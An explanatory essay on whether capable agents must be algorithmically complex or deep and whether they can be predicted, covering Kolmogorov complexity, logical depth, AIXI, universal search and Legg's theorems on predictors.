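# Must highly capable agents be algorithmically deep, and can they be predicted?

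## What it means for an agent to be complex, deep or predictable

Algorithmic information theory measures an object by the computer programs that can produce it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s. Its measures apply to anything that a string of bits can represent, including a number, a genome or an agent's behaviour. Two questions arise about an agent that does well at a wide range of tasks. The first is whether it must be deep, meaning that its best short description takes a great deal of computation to unpack. The second is whether a deep agent is hard to predict because of its depth.

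Neither question can be answered until its terms are defined. "Complex" has at least three meanings, and even quite simple examples can be complex in one sense but not in another. "Predictable" is also ambiguous, because someone might want to predict different things about an agent.

### Writing a policy down

An agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions, step after step, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a person. The agent's policy is the rule that maps everything it has observed so far to its next action. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) instead defines the rule as taking the current stimulus and the agent's internal state, and returning an action and an updated state. The two definitions agree for an agent that always starts in the same state and does not act at random, because its state is then a function of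 what it has observed. A policy describes only an agent's behaviour, so two programs have the same policy if they choose the same action after every possible history, even if they are written in different languages and one is a thousand times slower.

We can write a policy as a string by listing, in a fixed order, the action that follows each possible history up to some number of steps. An agent that sees one of two signals at each of twenty steps can face 2,097,150 different histories, so if it has two actions to choose from, its policy is a string of about two million bits. If the agent acts at random, the entries become probabilities, rounded to a fixed number of digits. Alternatively, we can count the random seed as part of the agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (Peter Sunehag, 2026) does this for language models, whose apparently random choice of words comes from a deterministic generator,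 so the seed, the model's state and its inputs together determine the whole run.

For an agent with no last step, the table never ends, so the natural choice is a program that takes any history and returns the action. Using a program instead of a table makes little difference, because the program, a few extra instructions and the number of steps are enough to print the table. It does matter whether the string encodes the whole policy or a single episode. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), for example, encodes one input, one output and the rule that the output should obey, and the complexity of that string reveals little about how the system would behave on other inputs.

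### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, and |p| is the length of program p. The program may run for any length of time. A string is compressible if it has a description much shorter than the string itself.

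Most strings are not compressible, because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be produced by a program more than k bits shorter than the string. For example, even the best possible compressor saves more than ten bits on fewer than one string in a thousand.

The value of K(x) depends on the choice of U, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every x. This constant is the length of a fixed prefix that makes the second machine imitate the first, so that it can run the first machine's programs. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett put this overhead at typically a few thousand bits for simple machines. After the talk behind that paper, an audience member asked about an operating system that prints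 the human genome whenever someone presses H. Bennett replied that this machine would still shift complexities by no more than a constant, but a rather large one, the information content of the genome. Any agent could be given a short description in the same way, by building it into the reference machine. A claim that a capable agent has a short description therefore means little unless the reference machine is simple and has no competence built in.

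No procedure computes K(x) for every x. Finding a short program that prints a string shows that the string is compressible, but failing to find one does not show that it is incompressible. Some short but very slow program might still print the string and halt, and no general method can determine in advance whether it will. In practice, people have only an upper bound on K for a particular large object, such as a trained neural network.

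### Logical depth

Bennett proposed logical depth to account for running time, which Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits.

The definition makes sense if we treat each program for x as a hypothesis about how x came to be. If a fast program for x could itself have been produced by a program s bits shorter, it contains s bits of redundancy, which Bennett counts as ad hoc assumptions. The program is fast because part of the answer is written into it. An object is deep if every fast program for it has this flaw, and s is the amount of redundancy at which we reject a program as an explanation. In the closely related probabilistic version of *Complexity in the Universe*,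 Bennett likens s to a significance level in statistics. At 20 bits, a quick origin for the object is less likely than twenty tails in a row, or about one chance in a million.

*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses an intuitive variant of logical depth that keeps the second parameter, s. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that produces x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. Using only the shortest program's running time would be simpler, but that measure would be unstable because a program one bit longer might be enormously faster.

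Deep objects exist, and Bennett gives a recipe for one. Suppose a universal computer runs coin tosses as its program, and only computations that finish in fewer than 2ᴺ steps count. The recipe prints the first N-bit string that such computations produce with probability below 2⁻ᴺᐟ². Such a string must exist, because the probabilities add up to at most 1 and there are too many N-bit strings for all of them to reach that threshold. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the recipe is short, yet random programs almost never produce it in fewer than 2ᴺ steps. It is 2ᴺ-deep with roughly N/2 bits of significance. The recipe takes doubly exponential time, so nobody could carry it out for an interesting N.

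Depth depends more on the choice of universal computer than Kolmogorov complexity does. In Bennett's example, one universal computer might need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t, so statements about depth hold only up to a polynomial in the running time. With that allowance, depth obeys what Bennett calls the slow growth law, under which a fast process almost never turns shallow objects into deep ones.

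### Sophistication

Coin tosses have maximal Kolmogorov complexity and no structure at all. Sophistication is an attempt to count only the structure. It starts from a description in two parts, which Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, sets out with finite sets as models. The first part is a program that lists a set S containing x. The second is the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits. If the two parts together are about as long as the shortest program for x, the model has captured every regularity in x, and x is a typical member of S: nothing singles it out more briefly than its place in the list. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest such model,

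soph(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

where c is a small tolerance.

A string of a million bits with zeros in the odd places and coin tosses in the even places has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500,000 bits but almost no sophistication. A tiny program can list all the strings with zeros in the odd places, and the remaining 500,000 bits only identify this one among them. *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (Bennett, 2018) gives this pattern as an example of trivial semi-order. Much the same would be true of an agent that broke ties between equally good moves by consulting a long stored list of coin tosses. The list could make up most of the policy's shortest description while adding nothing to the policy's sophistication.

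An object's sophistication cannot exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, because the set containing only that object is always an admissible model. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) gives this bound and also states that most strings have sophistication no greater than a constant, because the set of all strings of the same length is an adequate model for them. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can identify one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a 2026 paper that proposes a substitute measure for observers with limited computing power, attributes this difficulty to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem.

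Another reason to be wary of sophistication as a measure of agents is that it is logical depth on a different scale. Antunes and colleagues proved that the two measures agree up to logarithmic terms if each running time is replaced by the length of the shortest halting program that runs at least that long. Very short programs can run for astronomically long times, so this conversion turns any running time a physical computer could reach into a small number of bits. A policy therefore has tiny sophistication if any near-shortest program for it finishes in a feasible time, however clever its behaviour looks. Sophistication is also unstable, since for some strings slightly loosening the tolerance c reduces it by three quarters of the string's length.

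### Four objects on three scales

The table applies the three measures to four objects. Three are a million bits long. The fourth is a table of perfect play for Connect Four, the game in which two players drop discs into a seven-column, six-row grid and try to line up four.

| Object | Size written out | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | 1,000,000 bits | About 20 bits plus a constant | Shallow | Close to zero |
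| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Shallow, with overwhelming probability | Close to zero |
| The first million binary digits of pi | 1,000,000 bits | About 20 bits plus a constant | Possibly deep, unproved | Close to zero |
| Perfect-play table for Connect Four | 89.6 gigabytes | At most the length of the rules plus a solving program | 47 hours of computing by a known method; no proof that this is the least | Small, since its complexity is small |

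The zeros need only a loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to state. Pi needs the same number plus a fixed program for computing its digits, so *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) puts the complexity of its first n bits at about log₂ n. Coin tosses have no description much shorter than themselves, but they are shallow because a program that stores them in full is close to the shortest there is, and it only has to print them. Complexity and depth therefore vary independently. Bennett uses the second million digits of pi as his example of a string that might be deep, because a small, slow program produces them and nobody knows a small, fast one, though nobody has proved that none exists.

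The game table is the closest of the four to an agent. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed it from the rules alone. His program first found all 4,531,985,219,092 positions that can arise, then worked backwards from the full boards, marking each position as won, drawn or lost for the player to move. This took 47 hours on a single processor core. A player can use the table as a policy by checking each legal move and choosing one that leaves the opponent in a position marked lost, if there is one. The game cannot run past 42 discs, so a player who keeps doing this from a won position must win.

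Every bit of those 89.6 gigabytes follows from a few lines of rules, so the table is simple, but producing it took 47 hours. Writing it to disk at a gigabyte a second would take a minute and a half, so nearly all of that time went into working out what to write. Sunehag draws the same contrast between chess endgame tables, which are simple but deep, and incompressible strings. Strictly, Böck's figure is only an upper limit on the work required. An earlier estimate for a different method was 93 days on a machine with more memory, and a better encoding of the board accounted for much of the reduction. Some short program that nobody has thought of might reduce the time again.

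### Trading length for computation

Kolmogorov complexity allows a program unlimited time, which real agents do not have. To account for this limit, let k(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that reaches intelligence x using at most y computation. The length-compute curve plots k(x, y) against y for a fixed x. It can only fall or stay level as y grows, because any program that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one.

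Sunehag defines essentially this quantity as work-bounded complexity, which is the length of the shortest input with which a system reaches a given level of performance within a given amount of work. If the system is a bare universal computer, the input is simply a program. His version does not require intelligence to be a single number, since two levels of performance can be incomparable, each better on some tasks. One of his examples shows how a longer input can reduce the work. A procedure has to find a secret string of n bits and can check whether a guess is correct. Given the first few bits as a hint, it tries every way of completing them, so each bit added to the hint halves the work. For n = 40, it may need 2⁴⁰ trials, or about a trillion, with no hint, about a billion with ten bits, about a million with twenty, and only one with all forty. Other tasks need not follow so regular a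 pattern, and even this one might not, because a cleverer procedure might exist.

Böck measured how long a search program took to prove that the first player can force a win in Connect Four from the empty board. It took 9.2 seconds with an 89.6-gigabyte table to consult and 128 seconds without it, so the table made the program about fourteen times faster on this task.

At the far right of the curve, where computation is unlimited, k(x, y) settles at the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest policy that reaches level x. This may be much lower than the complexity of a given policy at the same level, which can contain any amount of arbitrary detail. Programs at the far left store their answers and look them up. For most tasks, such programs would be too large to build. An agent that sees one of two signals at each of 300 steps faces more than 10⁹⁰ histories, so a complete table would need more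 entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The budget y may cover everything the program does from its first step, including learning, or only the computation behind each action. AIXItl, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, has limits of the second kind. It caps both the length of the candidate policies it considers and their computing time per cycle of interaction.

The depth of a policy depends on the work needed to produce the whole string from a short description, while the time an agent takes over each action depends on the program it runs. A player with Böck's table moves at once, although the table took two days to compute. Conversely, a program that counts to a trillion before each press of the same button is very slow, but its policy is about as shallow as a policy can be. Sunehag distinguishes the work of obtaining a capability from the work of using it,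 and cites a neural network that plays chess strongly without searching after being trained on the results of a chess engine's search.

A seed program, the code that starts learning or searching, also differs from the grown agent, the policy that exists after the program has run on data. Bennett calls an object ambitious if it starts a computer on a long computation that eventually halts. Ambitious objects need not be deep, and some are random strings, because they need not contain evidence that the computation has already been done. A seed program can therefore be ambitious and shallow even if the grown agent is deep.

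A policy written as a table with 10⁹⁰ entries takes at least 10⁹⁰ steps to print, even if every entry reads "do nothing". So the interesting claim about a deep policy is that producing it takes much more work than writing it out.

### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

A prediction can be a single value, a range or a full set of probabilities, as Shalizi explains in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, and judging it requires a rule for how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Probabilities are in a sense the most complete form of prediction, and also the hardest to get right.

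Action prediction means saying in advance which action an agent will take next. The predictor knows the history so far and may or may not have the agent's program. If the agent uses random numbers and the predictor lacks the seed, the predictor can do no better than give the correct probability of each action. Outcome prediction means saying in advance what state of the world the agent's actions will bring about. The outcome usually depends on many actions, and on the environment as well as the agent.

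In Connect Four, a perfect first player's opening move is easy to predict. According to Böck's figures, only the centre column wins against best play, while two of the other six openings draw and four lose. Later in the game, several moves may preserve the win, and predicting which one the player will choose requires knowing how it breaks ties. The winner is predictable from the start, but the exact final arrangement of discs is also an outcome, and it depends on every move both players make. Anyone who claims that an agent's results are predictable therefore has to specify how finely they divide up the outcomes, since "the game will end within 42 moves" is a correct prediction about any two players.

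## The view that general intelligence has a short description

Some researchers think general intelligence has a short description, as the Connect Four table does. On this view, a short program could learn and plan well in almost any world, and everything intricate about a capable agent would follow from that program and the data it received. Marcus Hutter has developed this view in the most detail. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he compares intelligence to the rule z → z² + c, which generates endlessly varied fractal images, and to chemistry, which follows from a compact physical theory. He expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but he sees no reason to assume in advance that ideal rational behaviour lacks a simple description.

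Those comparisons show only that a short description is possible. The better argument is that Hutter wrote one, for an agent called AIXI that combines a method of prediction with a method of planning.

### Predicting with every program at once

The method of prediction is Solomonoff induction. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by consulting every program that could have produced the sequence so far. Each program p starts with weight 2^(−|p|), so one extra bit of length halves the weight. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out, and the rest vote in proportion to their weights. The total weight behind a sequence x is

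M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when its program is chosen by coin tosses. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the probability that symbol b comes next as M(xb)/M(x).

Suppose only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. If the 10-bit and 15-bit programs print 0 next and the 12-bit program prints 1, the method gives 0 a probability of 33/41, or about 80%.

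Solomonoff induction works because a weighted mixture cannot do much worse than any of its members. If a member has weight w, encoding the data with the mixture's predictions takes at most log₂(1/w) more bits than encoding it with that member's, however long the sequence. A source of complexity K has a weight of about 2^(−K), so Solomonoff induction needs at most about K more bits than a predictor that knew the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, state the guarantee in terms of errors. If the predictor that knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number of order √E.

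### AIXI in one line

AIXI applies the same weighting to worlds that respond to actions. In each cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, up to a last cycle m. Hutter's definition of the action is

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−|q|)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program q that, given the agent's actions, would return exactly these observations and rewards. Programs that contradict the past contribute nothing, and AIXI learns only by excluding them. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima work back from cycle m, averaging over possible observations and rewards and choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the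 result and repeats the calculation.

The formula needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that would settle an important uncertainty already has a high expected reward. It also needs no facts about vision, language or physics, because a universal computer can generate every computable world and the data determine which are likely, so the formula fits on one line. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable worlds with these weights, though another agent may beat it in a particular world. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, which Genewein and colleagues think could matter in practice.

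The agent's lifespan is harder to choose than it looks. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's long paper on AIXI, describes a world in which √l consecutive days of work earn l days of paid holiday. An agent with a finite life works first and then takes its holiday. If its life has no end, working a little longer would always earn a longer holiday, so it works forever and never receives any reward.

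The more serious difficulty is that a short definition need not be a short program. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. One obstacle is detecting exact ties between actions. A version that accepts actions within a small margin of the best is limit computable, but nobody can tell when its guesses have settled. For a fixed lifetime, the best policy is a finite table, so some program prints it, but the length of the definition does not limit the length of that program. Chaitin's halting probability, the chance that a random program halts, also has a one-line definition, yet the shortest program that prints its first n bits is about n bits long. In a related result, Shane Legg proved that a computable predictor must itself be complex if it is to learn every sequence up to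 a high complexity.

### Short programs that do run

AIXItl is a computable agent that limits each candidate policy to l bits and t steps per cycle. It does at least as well as the best policy within those limits whose claimed performance can be proved. Its code has a fixed length, and specifying limits of 1,000 bits and a trillion steps adds only about 50 bits. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives its computing time in a footnote as of order t·2^l, which is more than 10³⁰⁰ times t when l is 1,000.

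Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, is simpler. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a number. The method runs all programs side by side, gives each program p a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the computing time, where |p| is its length in bits, and checks whatever each one prints. If p finds an answer in time T, including the check, the search finds one within 2^|p|·T. If p takes one second, the search could take up to about twelve days when p is 20 bits long, and about 35,000 years when it is 40 bits long.

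In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) infer from this that a universal solver needs no data to solve problems with a checker, since it can try every candidate solution. Data make the solver faster because it can reuse parts of earlier solutions to encode useful methods more briefly, and each bit saved halves the search. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution. Their theory covers only tasks with a checker, which they admit leaves out most real problems.

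Hutter's 2002 algorithm gets rid of Levin's multiplying factor. Starting from any formal specification of a function, it does three things at once. A tenth of its time goes on listing every possible proof and picking out those which establish that some program computes the function within a stated time. Another tenth goes on evaluating those time bounds for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program currently has the lowest bound, in bursts that double in length. For every program p with a provable time bound t_p,

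time(x) ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

The doubling bursts can multiply the running time by up to 4, and dividing by their 80% share of the time raises that factor to 5. If the algorithm were given only the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps, it would run within a factor of five of any faster method with such a proof, once the matrices were large enough.

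"Large enough" can mean very large, because the constant c_p covers the search for the proof, and Hutter's bound on c_p doubles with every extra bit of proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence of text, the bound exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps.

Hutter also proved that one program can be both nearly the shortest provably correct program for a function and, on large inputs, within that factor of the fastest. A longer program saves at most a fixed number of steps. On the length-compute curve, extra length is therefore unnecessary if the inputs are large enough for c_p not to matter. But a longer program avoids those c_p steps by having the fast method written into it, and no physical computer will ever process inputs large enough to make 10³⁰⁰ steps negligible. The theorem also requires a formal specification, and Hutter says it does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

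Cruder approximations of AIXI do run on ordinary machines. One replaces the set of all programs with a family of sequence models that can be computed quickly, and replaces the full planning calculation with random sampling. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues still regard practical algorithms that scale as elusive, and compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not provide a design for an engine. But they suggest that training a very large model to predict text can count as a resource-bounded approximation to universal prediction.

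Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, dispute that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They asked 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to predict digits in streams generated by small programs. A mixture that gave a simple symbol-counting predictor a weight of one tenth could never fall more than 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) behind that predictor. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind it and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Three of the models later settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which is consistent with a mixture that gives the counting predictor a smaller weight. So prediction training does not reliably produce anything like Solomonoff's mixture in models of this size. This leaves open whether some other short recipe underlies their abilities.

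### Evidence from brains and from the history of AI

The universal algorithms show that short programs can be extremely capable given unlimited running time. Whether a short program can be capable in a reasonable time is an empirical question. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) treat it as one in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, where they ask how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming first. On the opposite view, which Salamon and her coauthors trace to the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the mind is a Swiss army knife of separate adaptations.

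Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. This suggests that intelligence is not a collection of special tricks, because adding more of the same brain tissue would then not help much, just as no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second. But a bigger brain also has more room for what it learns, so the correlation is stronger evidence that the brain's design is simple than that the adult mind is. AI developers have since run a similar experiment. Genewein and colleagues report that performance often improves along approximate power laws as developers add parameters, data and computation, but they also credit progress to better built-in assumptions and more efficient search.

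Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it seems fairly easy for evolution to produce from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Salamon and colleagues add that nervous systems themselves might have been an improbable accident, which observers would find in their own past however rare it was. However, people navigate effortlessly but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which suggests that evolution produces specific abilities more easily than general ones. Salamon and colleagues also reviewed the history of AI and found roughly balanced evidence, including general inventions such as Bayesian networks and special-purpose ones such as Google's PageRank.

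Salamon and colleagues concluded that all this evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility, and called it "extremely preliminary". That seems right, because their observations concern how hard it is to find or enlarge a design, which is only loosely connected to how many bits it takes to write the design down.

### The seed and the grown agent

A short program can develop into a mind that looks enormously complicated, yet its Kolmogorov complexity hardly increases. To explain why, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The program's code completely describes the winner, however intricate it is, so the winner's Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed the length of that code by more than a constant.

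For a closed deterministic system in general, the state after t steps needs only the starting program and the number t:

K(state after t steps) ≤ K(program) + K(t) + c

A computer taking 10¹⁸ steps a second for ten billion years would reach a step number t that takes about 120 bits to write. This applies to the whole state and to anything the program marks out, such as the winner of the tournament. A part the program doesn't mark out can be far more complex than the whole. Yudkowsky supposes that the laws of physics, and therefore the history of the universe, might fit in 500 bits. The Earth alone would take vastly more, because a description would have to locate it among everything else those laws produce.

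Real agents are not closed. AIXI, as Hutter puts it, is "born" knowing essentially nothing about the world, and a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher to keep it from running its battery flat. Let π be the policy of such a learner at birth and h the history it has observed so far. The grown agent is π with h already filled in, and so

K(grown agent) ≤ K(π) + K(h) + c

The seed, π, plausibly has a short description. It does not follow that the grown agent has one too, since it can contain as many bits as its data. A learner that forgets most of what it sees may need far fewer bits, but one that can name the world's rivers must have obtained those names from somewhere.

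The human genome gives an upper bound on the length of a seed. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, which makes 6 billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. A generally intelligent adult develops from it in about two decades, and unlike AIXItl, this takes a feasible amount of computation. A seed could be much shorter, since the genome also encodes the rest of the body and much of it is repetitive.

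But the genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the cell is part of the machine that runs the program. Like Bennett's genome-printing computer, such a machine can hide a great deal of information. The 750-megabyte figure also excludes everything a person sees, hears and learns from other people, all of which belongs to h. Nor does it measure the work of finding the seed. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, conjectures that finding programs for general intelligence is computationally intractable, and that evolution succeeded by a fluke, which can be noticed only on planets where it happened. Its author described the supporting argument as "handwaving", but the conjecture is consistent with a genome of that size.

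### Whether Kolmogorov complexity forbids self-improvement

If running a program adds almost no complexity, a program might seem unable to make itself smarter. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a version of this argument from Twitter. According to this version, a more intelligent program must be more complex because it predicts more of the world, and a program cannot output another program more complex than itself, so no program can write a more intelligent successor.

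The second premise is true up to a constant, but the first is false. A bad predictor can be extremely complex, because a full description has to include every peculiar mistake it makes, while a short program can specify an ideal reasoner. Yudkowsky makes the same point about mathematics. A program that correctly decides which programs halt, for all programs up to some size, must have a complexity roughly equal to that size. But adding complexity does not necessarily add mathematical ability, since taking in "a bucket of random bits" would also raise an agent's complexity.

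The argument also doesn't account for computation time. Böck's solver and the table it writes have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, but a program that replaced the solver with the table would improve, because it would choose its moves noticeably faster.

The argument does work in one special case. If a program is already the shortest that reaches its level, even with unlimited time, and every better program is longer by more than the constant, then it cannot write a better one without outside information. As one commenter on the post observed, most programs are nowhere near that limit, and a first AI written by people is unlikely to be at it. A sealed mind also faces absolute limits. It could not work out how a coin landed in the next room, and Yudkowsky accepts that it could never solve certain problems about the longest-running small programs, though he places those problems beyond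 the reach of even a civilization unimaginably larger than ours.

Zenil and colleagues have put the dispute on a firmer basis. They agree that the conservation of information sets an upper limit without determining which methods work within it. They object to systems that train on their own output, because a successor that perfectly copies its predecessor's distribution is no better than the predecessor. Improvement requires a test whose result does not depend on the system's own judgment, such as an experiment, a measurement or a proof checker. Such a test can be very short. The rules of Connect Four are enough to take a program from random play to perfect play without any recorded games.

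### Searching all programs for the best one

A popular argument on internet forums is that intelligence is trivially simple because it could be found by a simple search. The search runs every program up to some length for some number of steps, scores each on a test of intelligence, and returns the one with the highest score. The search loop is tiny, and limits of a billion bits and 10¹⁵ steps take about 80 bits to state. So the Kolmogorov complexity of the best program within those limits is at most the length of the test plus a little more.

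The usual reply is that running time counts against capability. Commenters on *Computation complexity of AGI design* debated whether AIXItl's performance guarantee makes it smarter than a human brain. The post's author answered that AIXItl matches a brain only with a slowdown of 2^n, where n is the length of a program that emulates the brain, and that any sensible measure of intelligence has to take resources into account. By that standard, an agent that begins with an astronomically long search is not intelligent, because it would act too late to be useful.

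The post measures complexity as length plus the logarithm of running time. One commenter pointed out that under this measure a search lasting 2¹⁰⁰ years adds only about 160 bits, fewer than it takes to write down many of the problems it might be solving, and proposed counting the full running time instead of its logarithm.

The reply applies to the searcher but not to the program that the search returns. If the test requires candidates to answer within a second, the winner will be fast. It will also have a short description, because the search that found it can be described briefly, and all the heavy computation happens when that search is run. So an agent can act quickly and still have low Kolmogorov complexity.

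A stronger objection is that the test may be long. Genewein and colleagues note that the universal measure of intelligence that AIXI maximizes is uncomputable, so the search needs a different test, one that a program can run. If that test covers knowledge of the real world, it has to contain the answers or a way to check them, and those bits count towards the length of the winning program's description.

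## The view that capable agents need long descriptions

The opposing view is that no short program could be generally capable. Some supporters argue that the seed program must be long because no short learning method works in every world. Others argue that the grown agent must be long because there is so much to know about the world. The most precise result on either side is a theorem about seed programs that predict.

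### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Solomonoff induction learns any computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a computable method could be comparably general and still be simple. His predictors are programs that take any finite string of bits, always halt, and output one bit as a forecast of the next. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor p can learn to predict an infinite sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some number m such that

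p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m

It makes only finitely many mistakes, though nobody needs to know when it has made the last one. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that keeps writing it out forever.

A short predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always forecasts 0 learns a sequence that begins with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros, because it makes no mistakes after the tosses. Legg's theorem instead concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

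The proof takes an arbitrary predictor p and builds a sequence that p always gets wrong. The first bit is the opposite of what p outputs when given no data, and each later bit is the opposite of what p outputs when given all the bits before it. Since p always halts, every bit can be computed, and p is wrong at every step. Suppose, for example, that p forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, and forecasts 0 when there is a tie. The procedure then produces 10101010…, an obvious pattern in which p gets every bit wrong.

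The program that writes this sequence consists of p and a few extra lines that feed it the history and flip its output. The sequence is therefore at most a constant c more complex than p, however complicated p may be. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence built against it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But its complexity is also at most K(p) + c, and so

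K(p) > n − c

The same problem arises when p forecasts with probabilities. The procedure can always choose the bit to which p assigns the lower probability, and p then does no better than a coin flip.

Legg also showed that this bound is nearly tight, by describing a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The obvious method is to run all programs of up to n bits, discard those that contradict the data, and forecast with one that remains. Some programs stall without ever producing another symbol, however, and no general method can tell a stalled program from a slow one. Legg's predictor gets round this by storing a single number h, which is how many of these programs go on producing output for ever. To forecast the bit after the first k, it runs them all in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 symbols, then uses the first in a fixed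 order whose output matches the data. The programs that eventually stall can mislead it only for a while. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs to count, so h takes about n bits to store, and the whole predictor takes

n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c bits

For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. Almost all of the length comes from h. Much like Chaitin's halting probability, h contains information about which programs run for ever, but no facts about the world.

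A further theorem shows that for every n there is a single sequence, of complexity about n, that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn. Legg points out that the extra bits in a successful predictor must be information that nobody could learn by observing the sequence, because the predictor already has unlimited data.

Legg extends these results to reinforcement learners, which are agents that choose actions to earn reward, arguing that they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. He only outlines the argument, but a simple case makes it exact. Suppose an agent sees a sequence one bit at a time and receives a reward whenever its action matches the next bit. An agent that eventually earns the reward every time has learned to predict the sequence. If it can do so for every sequence of complexity up to n, its own complexity must be about n or more. AIXI is exempt from this bound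 only because it is not computable.

### How slow the troublesome sequences are

Legg also proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The earlier theorem seems to rule out a short program for general intelligence, but this result makes it matter much less in practice.

After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the data and continues for at least one more symbol, then uses the first of these, in a fixed order, to predict the next symbol. Once n is large enough, the list will include a program that generates the sequence. Any earlier program that generates a different sequence will eventually contradict the data. The predictor doesn't need to store the number h, because the time limit cuts off programs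 that stall.

But forecasting this way is slow. There are almost 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs and each gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, so a forecast after 50 bits takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer taking 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 160,000 years.

A sequence that forces its predictor to be long must therefore be one that no program generates within the limit. However far the sequence has run, some later symbol will take 2ⁿ steps or more. At the hundredth symbol, that would take about 40,000 years on the same computer. Legg describes these sequences as "practically impossible to compute" and notes that 2ⁿ could be replaced by a faster-growing function, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. With 2ⁿ, the limit after a thousand bits is already more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. An agent is unlikely to meet a deterministic data source that a program can generate, but only in more time than that. So if computing time is unlimited, the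 theorem gives little reason to think that a capable agent in the actual world needs a long seed.

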